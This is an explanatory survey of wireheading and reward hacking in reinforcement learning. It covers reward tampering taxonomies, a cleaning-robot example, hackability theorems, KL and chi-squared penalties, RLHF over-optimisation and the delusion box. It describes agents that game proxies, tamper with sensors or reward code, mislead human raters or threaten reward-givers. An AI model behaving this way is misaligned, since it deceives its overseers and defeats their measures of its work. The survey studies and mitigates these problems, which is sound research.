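# Reward definitions and their susceptibility to wireheading and reward hacking

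## What are wireheading and reward hacking?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to high scores become more frequent. Designers choose the reward to stand in for something they want, such as a clean floor or a useful answer, but the stand-in is rarely perfect. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores high on the reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted. Wireheading is a form of reward hacking in which the agent gets its high score by interfering with the mechanism that produces the score. The idea goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s, and researchers still disagree about how broadly to define wireheading.

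### The reinforcement-learning loop

Suppose the makers of a household robot want a clean floor. They cannot inspect the floor all day, so they write a short program that scores the image from the robot's camera. The fewer dirty patches the image contains, the higher the score.

At each time step the world is in some *state*, which includes where the robot and the dirt are and whether the lens is clear. The robot cannot access the state directly, but gets an *observation*, here the image, which carries part of the information. It picks an *action*, such as driving forward or switching on the brush. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*. The robot's *policy*, which training changes, is the rule that chooses an action based on what the robot has observed so far, or more generally assigns a probability to each possible action.

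An agent that grabbed the largest immediate reward at every step would plan badly, so the usual objective adds up rewards over time. The *return* of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and the expectation averages over the random outcomes that can occur while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 10, and a single reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

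The formula has no term for dirt. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) distinguishes the implemented reward, which depends only on the observation, from the intended reward, which depends on the true state. The robot's makers can't see the whole floor at every moment, so they can't compute the intended reward and instead train the robot on the camera score, a *proxy reward*. A policy that hacks the reward has a high return on the proxy reward and a low return on the intended reward.

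### From the floor to the learning update

The score reaches the robot through a chain of physical steps, which together make up the reward process. Light from the floor enters the lens, and the camera turns it into an image. The scoring program, which is the *reward function*, takes the image and returns a number. The robot's memory stores the number. A learning algorithm then reads it and shifts the policy towards the actions that preceded high numbers. (Whether a policy shaped in this way comes to pursue reward as a goal is a separate question, and an open one.)

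In many systems, a person's judgments add another step. The makers show the person clips of the robot at work, ask which clip is better, and fit the reward function to the answers instead of writing the scoring program by hand.

The robot can raise its score in at least five ways, assuming that the scoring program finds no dirt in a black image.

| What the robot does | What it changes | Name |
|---|---|---|
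| Sweeps the dirt into its bin | The amount of dirt on the floor | The intended task |
| Pushes the dirt under the sofa, out of view | Where the dirt lies | Gaming |
| Sticks tape over the lens | The information that the reward function reads | Input tampering |
| Edits the scoring code | The reward function | Function tampering |
| Misleads the person who rates its work | The human feedback that trains the reward function | Feedback tampering |

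When the dirt goes under the sofa, the camera and code work as designed, and the score is correct for what the camera sees. The fault is in what the makers chose to score. Each of the three kinds of tampering instead breaks part of the process that produces the score, and all three count as wireheading. Feedback tampering is slower than the others because the score rises only after the misled person's ratings have reshaped the reward function.

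A robot could also overwrite the reward that the code outputs, without changing the code itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, group this with changes to the reward function, which seems sensible because the effect on learning is the same. One of their examples uses a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score.

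An agent can game its reward without such sophistication. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a close simulation of the sofa case in a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The proxy reward counts the cells that do not read as dirty, up to a maximum of 24, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered all the dirt it stood on scored 24.0 on the proxy and delivered nothing. A designer who looked only at the sensor could not have distinguished it from the policy that cleaned as intended, which scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches on average.

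Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates each action's return, on the sensor's score alone. After 500 episodes it reached a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0, having covered two patches and delivered none. The grid starts at 20 and ends at 23, a gain of three, but Osei's later check records a gain of two. This one-cell discrepancy does not change the qualitative result.

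The environment also permits an unusually exact statement of the gap. Over any episode,

proxy gain = deliveries + (patches covered + patches picked up but never delivered).

The bracketed term measures the full difference between the proxy reward and the intended one, so an agent penalised for it should stop cheating. Osei's penalised agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches. It also had demonstrations of honest cleaning and 300 extra episodes of training, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to the penalty. Both agents trained on one fixed layout. The larger limitation is that Osei had to know every way to cheat in advance to write the term, which is easy in a 25-cell environment but would be hard in a living room.

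### Points of attack inside the agent

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the most detailed account of where wireheading can occur. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally with unlimited computing power and exists outside its environment. In this idealised model, AIXI sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards, but its actions cannot affect its own parts. A real robot is part of its environment, and its actions can affect its own parts. Majha and colleagues move the agent's parts into the environment a few at a time and work out which of them the agent would gain by changing.

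Suppose an agent can alter only its observations and its reward signal, and the reward depends directly on the state. The agent gains by overwriting the reward signal, but it gains nothing by altering its observations, because the reward does not depend on them. If the agent can also alter the reward function, it can rewrite that function so that every state earns the maximum reward.

In practice, a robot can't access the state directly, so its reward function has to read observations. This adds two more things a robot could tamper with. The first is the observation, which the tape on the lens replaces. The second is the observation function, which maps states of the room to images. A robot could change this function by installing a camera driver that always outputs a picture of a clean floor.

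A designer might respond by rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room, so that it earns nothing by shutting its eyes. If its beliefs are sensible, it will still believe the dirt is there when it can't see it. But beliefs are also stored in memory, so the robot can edit them directly. It can also replace the subroutine that updates beliefs with one that treats any image as evidence of a clean room. The robot can therefore attack any of six targets: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the observation function, the belief and the belief update. Attacks on the first two are function tampering, and attacks on the other four are input tampering. The list omits the human rater because Majha and colleagues assume that programmers write the reward function before launch and never revise it.

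Majha and colleagues demonstrated four of the six attacks, all but those on beliefs, in AIXIjs, a simulator that runs a scaled-down approximation of AIXI on grids of 7 to 20 cells a side. Each grid contained a blue tile that tampered with one part of the agent on contact. In one version, the tile replaced all later rewards with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, roughly 10^16. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. Majha and colleagues note that wireheading is "almost by definition" the sensible course for a reward maximiser, and the result is best read as an illustration of that point. The agents planned explicitly for reward and knew the layout from the start, apart from the position of the reward dispenser, so the demonstration is much weaker evidence about agents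 that have to discover a tampering opportunity by trial and error.

### Where the word comes from

The original case of wireheading involved a real wire, an electrode in a rat's brain. In the early 1950s, James Olds placed the rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a shock. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that the rat soon had an apparatus that let it trigger the current itself, and that it worked for the current energetically and persistently. X-ray images suggested that the electrode's tip lay in or near the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain. Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal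 area* (1954). Later retellings describe a more extreme effect. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the noun "wirehead" after the experiment, in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. In the story, a man appears to have starved while a device plugged into his skull stimulated his pleasure centre.

The parallel with the robot is fairly close. In an ordinary rat, food activates the brain's reward circuitry through the senses, and the reward strengthens whatever behaviour found the food. The electrode bypasses the senses and stimulates that circuitry directly, which strengthens pressing the switch instead. The metaphor tends to hide the fact that the experimenters installed this shortcut and gave the rat the switch, whereas the worry about artificial agents is that they will find or build a shortcut themselves.

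### A dispute over scope

Researchers agree about a robot that overwrites its own reward counter but disagree about almost everything else. Africa and Ting define wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which an agent tampers with the channel through which its performance is observed. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading as separate from specification gaming, which exploits flaws in the design of a reward function, and conjecture that these two cover all the ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'. Everitt and colleagues prefer "reward tampering", which they define as inappropriate influence on the reward process, excluding gaming. They mention "wireheading" only as a name others use for tampering with the reward program or its output. The tape on the lens is tampering but not wireheading in that narrow sense. Everitt and colleagues also count feedback tampering as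 a form of function tampering because it eventually changes the reward function.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". Pushing dirt under the sofa would count as exploiting a flawed scoring rule, while editing the scoring code would presumably count as exploiting a bug or missing constraint in the environment.

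Wireheading and reward hacking seem to need different fixes. In the robot example, a second camera behind the sofa stops the gaming but doesn't protect the code, while locking the code leaves the robot with the same incentive to use the space behind the sofa. A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's post *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) questioned whether the distinction matters, since the cure in every case is a reward function that matches the real goal. Africa and Ting disagree, and the example suggests that they are right, because even a perfect reward function doesn't help once the agent can replace it.

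From here on, *reward hacking* is the general term, with gaming and wireheading as its two kinds. *Wireheading* and *reward tampering* mean the same thing and cover input, function and feedback tampering. This follows another commenter's proposal under Armstrong's post to group gaming and tampering together and sort tampering by its target.

The scheme still needs a way to distinguish taping over the lens from pushing dirt under the sofa, since both leave the dirt in the house and remove it from the picture. Africa and Ting call an action "task-focused" if it affects the observation only through the state, so that once the state is known, knowing the action gives no further information about what the camera will show. Pushing dirt under the sofa passes this test, because the picture follows from where the dirt now lies. Taping over the lens fails, provided that the lens is not part of the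 state. If the state includes the lens, as in the earlier description of the loop, it also includes the tape, and the act passes. The test therefore doesn't determine where the room ends and the measuring apparatus begins. Everitt and colleagues accept the same consequence for their own definition, which depends on conditions that the user assumes will hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. They note that a standard model of states, actions and rewards is not enough to tell whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function.

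### Armstrong's barometers

Armstrong takes this further with a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what goes down the wire. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong calls all of these clear wireheading. He hesitates to say the same when the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because the pressure really would rise, even though the result would be a disaster nobody wanted.

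His definition is meant to capture the difference. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure" that goal, and the channel then stops measuring it. The distinction depends mainly on the word "narrow". A barometer and the air around it are tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide is as large as what the designers cared about.

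The domes show that there is no sharp line between wireheading and other behavior. If the domes grow until they merge into a single dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. One commenter objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the intermediate cases would never arise. That may be true of optimal agents, but Armstrong's claim is about how to classify an act, so it holds even if no agent ever builds medium-sized domes. Similarly, when the cleaning robot pushes dirt out of its camera's view, this looks like an attack on the measurement if the camera covers one corner, but comes close to doing the job if the camera covers nearly the whole floor.

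The definition also depends on the designer's goal. Armstrong argues that if the designer wanted a high score in a contest and did not mind how the AI got it, an AI that takes over the scoring is doing its job. Similarly, an owner who wants a photograph of a tidy room has no reason to object to dirt under the sofa. Judging whether an agent is wireheading therefore requires knowing the intended reward as well as the agent's behaviour and the reward it receives. When designers are vague about what they want, the classification is also vague.

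### Four ways of defining a reward

The links an agent can attack, and the gaps it can game, depend on where the reward comes from. Proposals fall into four broad families:

- An *external signal* is a number that reaches the agent from outside, such as a game score, a sensor reading or the press of a button, and the camera score is one.
- A *target-state reward* pays the agent for reaching, or staying near, a specified state, such as a floor with no dirt on it.
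- A *preference-based reward* pays the agent for satisfying human preferences, which it usually learns from people's choices, ratings or behaviour.
- A *self-generated reward* comes from the agent's own predictions, answers, confidence or verdicts, as when the robot grades its own cleaning and trains on the grade.

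## When can an imperfect reward be optimised without being hacked?

Wherever a reward comes from, its designers are likely to leave something out, and sometimes the omission does no harm. Suppose the household robot has three rooms to clean. Its owner values a clean kitchen at 3, a clean hall at 2 and a clean study at 2, but the reward function has no term for the study. Compare two of the robot's possible policies:

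| Policy | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 3 | 3 |
| Hall and study | 4 | 2 |

If training moves the robot from "hall and study" to "kitchen only", its score rises by 1 and the owner loses 1.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a definition on this kind of reversal. A proxy is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

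$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi)<J_{\text{intended}}(\pi')$$

If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy return can never lower the intended return. A proxy passes this test trivially if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score. The interesting question is whether a proxy can omit something that matters and still pass.

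In the three-room house, the proxy can be optimised without being hacked if the study is worth little enough. A robot that either cleans or skips each room has eight policies, and the proxy scores them 0, 2, 3 or 5. The study can reverse the order of two policies only if it is worth more than the gap between their scores. The smallest gap is 1, so the proxy is unhackable if the study is worth 1 or less.

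Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser rule of thumb, that a reward can safely omit things if their total value is less than the value of any single thing it includes. The rule works for their own example, in which the rewarded rooms have equal value, but it fails here. The study is worth 1.5 to the owner, less than either the kitchen at 3 or the hall at 2, yet the hall and study together are worth 3.5, more than the kitchen. Rounding causes a similar problem. If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 for each ranks the first two together above the third, although the owner would prefer the third.

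### Why randomising makes almost every proxy hackable

The eight policies are all deterministic. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, even a study worth 0.1 makes the proxy hackable. Cleaning only the study earns 0.1 on the intended reward and nothing on the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen, one day in a hundred, earns an average of 0.03 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but leaves the owner worse off.

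Skalse and colleagues proved that choosing more carefully what to leave out of the proxy reward does not avoid the problem. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if neither the proxy nor the intended reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if it ranks them in the same order as the intended reward.

The proof relies on the fact that returns are linear. Let the *visit count* F^π(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is then

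$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

so the policy determines the visit counts and the reward function supplies the weights. If we picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the return rises steadily in one direction, like the height of a tilted plane.

Let u be the unit vector in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest, and let v be the same for the intended return. Visit counts can't vary freely, because the robot must enter a room before cleaning it, so u and v include only changes that some policy could make. A small step in the direction u − v changes the proxy return in proportion to u·(u − v) = 1 − u·v and the intended return in proportion to v·(u − v) = u·v − 1. Unless u and v coincide, the first is positive and the second is negative. If the starting policy gives every action some probability, a small enough step leads to another policy,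 and the two form a reversed pair.

A designer can't avoid this by considering only policies that already score well, because the step is still possible among policies that score within some margin of the best. It is also possible among policies that are nearly deterministic but explore a little.

By contrast, a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added it as a correction. The original proof gradually rotates the intended reward's direction towards one that would reverse some pair of policies, and stops when a pair first ties. The resulting reward ties policies that the intended reward ranked differently, but reverses no pair.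 If the visit counts all lie on one line, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the opposite order or make them all equal, so it cannot tie just one pair.

The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer who doesn't know the intended ranking can't recognise it. The stricter theorem still applies to most modern agents, because they choose actions by probability and training adjusts those probabilities continuously.

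A perfect reward function does not remove the problem for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains that an error in the model can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Even when the set of policies is finite, there may be no non-trivial case in which such an error is harmless.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to reach either policy. A dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable merely because some possible policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. The theorem therefore shows that hacking is possible under nearly any proxy, but whether it happens depends on where optimisation starts and how far it goes.

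### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks what they want within it. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The intended reward is short commutes, and average speed is a sensible proxy because the two go together in normal driving. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars on average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

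In their definition, a proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the intended reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a *reference policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy. This is a weaker standard than Skalse's, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable.

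Suppose the robot has time to clean only one of the three rooms each day, and the reference policy picks the room at random. The intended rewards are 3, 2 and 2, the proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the correlation between them is about 0.76. The policy with the highest proxy reward cleans the kitchen every day and earns an intended reward of 3, compared with an average of 2.33 for the reference policy. This is not hacking by Laidlaw's definition, although the proxy is hackable by Skalse's.

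Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much a policy π improves on the reference policy π₀. Write R for the intended reward, R̃ for the proxy, and σ for the standard deviation of each under the reference policy. A policy's *occupancy* μ is its visit counts scaled to add up to 1, and returns here use the same scaling. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

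provided that π never does anything that π₀ never does. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the two occupancies differ. To compute it, square the new policy's share of each state and action, divide by the reference policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1.

The bound follows from measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages and splitting the proxy into two parts. One part is r times the intended reward, and the other is a remainder uncorrelated with it under the reference policy. The remainder averages zero while the robot behaves like the reference policy, and it can add at most the square-root term to the score as the robot's behaviour shifts. Any gain beyond that must come from the intended reward. For the robot that always cleans the kitchen, χ² is 2, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.09. The actual improvement is 0.67.

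This suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty, λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation r is weaker.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to maximise a reward learned from people's choices, minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Laidlaw and colleagues propose changing both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference.

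The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in a given state, whereas Laidlaw's penalty compares how often the policies end up in each state (their occupancy). In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the reference policy in its actions. Over time, though, it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, and a penalty on occupancy detects this change.

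Chi-squared also penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL. If the reference policy does something one time in a thousand and the new policy does it half the time, the KL divergence is about 2.8 and √χ² is about 16. If the reference policy does it one time in a million, KL rises only to 6.2, while √χ² reaches 500.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. The table gives each method's median intended reward over five training runs at its best penalty strength; higher is better.

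| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on occupancy | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
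| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five settings. For the language model, however, it is mathematically the same as a penalty on actions, so only the choice of χ² over KL made a difference there. In the tomato-watering setting, the proxy rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear watered, which is closer to wireheading than to gaming. The penalty can limit both wireheading and gaming, as long as the reference policy seldom tampers.

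However, the penalty discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, good or bad. In the pandemic simulator, training on the intended reward improved on the reference policy by 9.6, while the penalised policy improved on it by only 1.1. The occupancy penalty is also harder to compute, because it needs a second neural network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate how the two occupancies differ. For every method, the results in the table are better than a designer should expect in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength required measuring the intended reward, which a designer ordinarily can't do.

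Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that Laidlaw's second network received too little training, so its estimates were poor and some policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. More training reduced this. They also replaced the penalty with one derived from the worst case, in which the intended reward is the least favourable of all rewards with correlation r to the proxy. The resulting policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's, as expected given that they were optimised for this, and remained competitive on the intended reward. Liu and colleagues still had to choose r by trial, and settled on values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

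### Why a KL penalty can fail

The slow growth of the KL penalty matters most when the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the intended reward plus an error, and studies the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

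Suppose that, under the starting model, an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, because it would get errors of at least t on a fraction 10/t of occasions. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 when t is 1,000, and about 0.0003 when t is a million. The policy can therefore get the same gain with almost no penalty by exploiting larger errors less often. Its outputs are nearly always those of the starting model, so it is no more useful. If the probability of an error above t were instead e^−t, the same change would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 however large t was.

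Kwa and colleagues proved that, in general, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while the intended reward stays at about the level of the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets the intended reward rise without limit, provided that outputs of unlimited quality are possible.

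The result is about which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found scores that were close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence that those two models were not vulnerable in this way, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

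Another option is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

Replacing KL with a different divergence also helps. In the example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergences, a family that approaches KL at one end and includes log(1 + χ²). They proved that capping the Rényi divergence limits the reward a policy can gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where capping KL does not. In their experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the proxy closer to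 the intended reward than KL did.

### Measuring over-optimisation

*Reward over-optimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the intended reward falls. Pan and colleagues (2022) provided early systematic evidence of reward hacking. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan's team built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five. In some cases the intended reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed.

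Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its choices. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and then declined.

Tails alone don't easily explain this decline, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. If large errors occur only on mediocre answers, for example, the highest-scoring answers will be mediocre even without a heavy tail. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

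Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to the picture. In their model, the best achievable gain in intended reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning treats each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve of quality. A budget of K allows about as much selection as taking the best of e^K draws, and the best of n draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the data can't support more selection than picking the best of those. Beyond that point, extra optimisation has no information about quality to work with. The right budget therefore grows only with log M, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies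 raising K by about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, had each proxy select the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. With clean labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. Over the 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by only 40%. The pattern also held when label noise changed about a third of the comparisons.

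Collecting new feedback during training also has diminishing returns. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. It also describes similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Other researchers have tried to do without the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained not to overrate unfamiliar answers. It reports that policies trained on this model needed no KL penalty, whereas policies trained on the ordinary proxy did much worse without one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients during training. This worked better than the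 KL penalty in most comparisons, although periodically resetting the reference model did slightly better when the reward model was most accurate.

Most of these measurements have the weakness that they use another model in place of human judgment. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work tests with human preferences and with actual training instead of selection among answers. A gold model is also a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues omitted from their comparison the result for a language model trained directly on the gold reward, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too.

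## Which kinds of ideal agent would choose to deceive their own senses?

Penalties on unfamiliar behaviour restrain an agent that starts close to a trusted policy. Older work examines what a perfect planner without this restraint would do if it could rewrite its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) made the first direct comparison of reward definitions on this question, using four agents that differ only in what they maximise.

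### Four agents built from one template

All four are versions of AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. An agent of this type does not know which world it is in. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a prior weight. For a history h of actions and observations, ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit it, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to observing o next if it takes action a. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, where the value of a history is

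$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The utility u(h) scores the latest step of the history h, which has length |h|. The weight w determines how much that step matters to an agent planning at time t. The four agents differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Weight w(t, k) on a future step k |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
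| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$, so each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The reinforcement-learning agent has an external reward, the goal-seeking agent has a target-state reward that depends only on what it observes, and the prediction-seeking agent has a very simple self-generated reward. Unlike these three, the knowledge-seeking agent gains utility as ρ(h) shrinks, so it benefits from observations that rule out many of the worlds it had thought possible.

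### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then give each agent a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent sends out a pair, ⟨d, a⟩. The action a goes to the world, which returns an observation o^e. The program d goes to the box and turns that observation into another one, so what the agent receives is

$$o=d(o^{e})$$

In the household robot, the box could be a camera driver that the robot can reprogram. At the start, d leaves everything unchanged. The world has no access to d, so nothing in it can react to the deception.

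For the reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, and it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. The only thing that holds it back is doubt about whether the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to that, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P(DB), because the agent gets 1 if the box is there and no less than 0 if it isn't. Not using it is worth at most

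$$r\,P(DB)+1-P(DB)$$

which makes the generous assumption that in a world without a box, honest work earns the maximum. The first quantity exceeds the second once

$$P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With r = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. If the agent is 75% confident in the box, using it is worth at least 0.75 and honest work is worth at most 0.70.

A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold, to about 0.91 when r = 0.9, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work earns the maximum reward. The formula gives an upper limit on how high P(DB) can go before the agent switches. A robot that expects 0.6 from honest work whether or not there is a box would switch by the time P(DB) exceeds 0.6.

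The goal-seeking agent doesn't need a stream of rewards, but each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has length n, and producing those observations honestly takes l steps. If the agent assigns probability P(DB) to the box existing, using the box is worth more than P(DB)·2^(−n), while honest work is worth at most 2^(−l). The agent will therefore use the box if P(DB) exceeds 2^(n−l). For example, if the goal is to see a clean floor, which takes ten steps to achieve and one step to forge, the agent will use the box if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 500 chance that the box exists. Much of this willingness to act on weak evidence comes from the steep discounting. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be about 91%, so the agent could still choose the box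 but would need good evidence that it exists.

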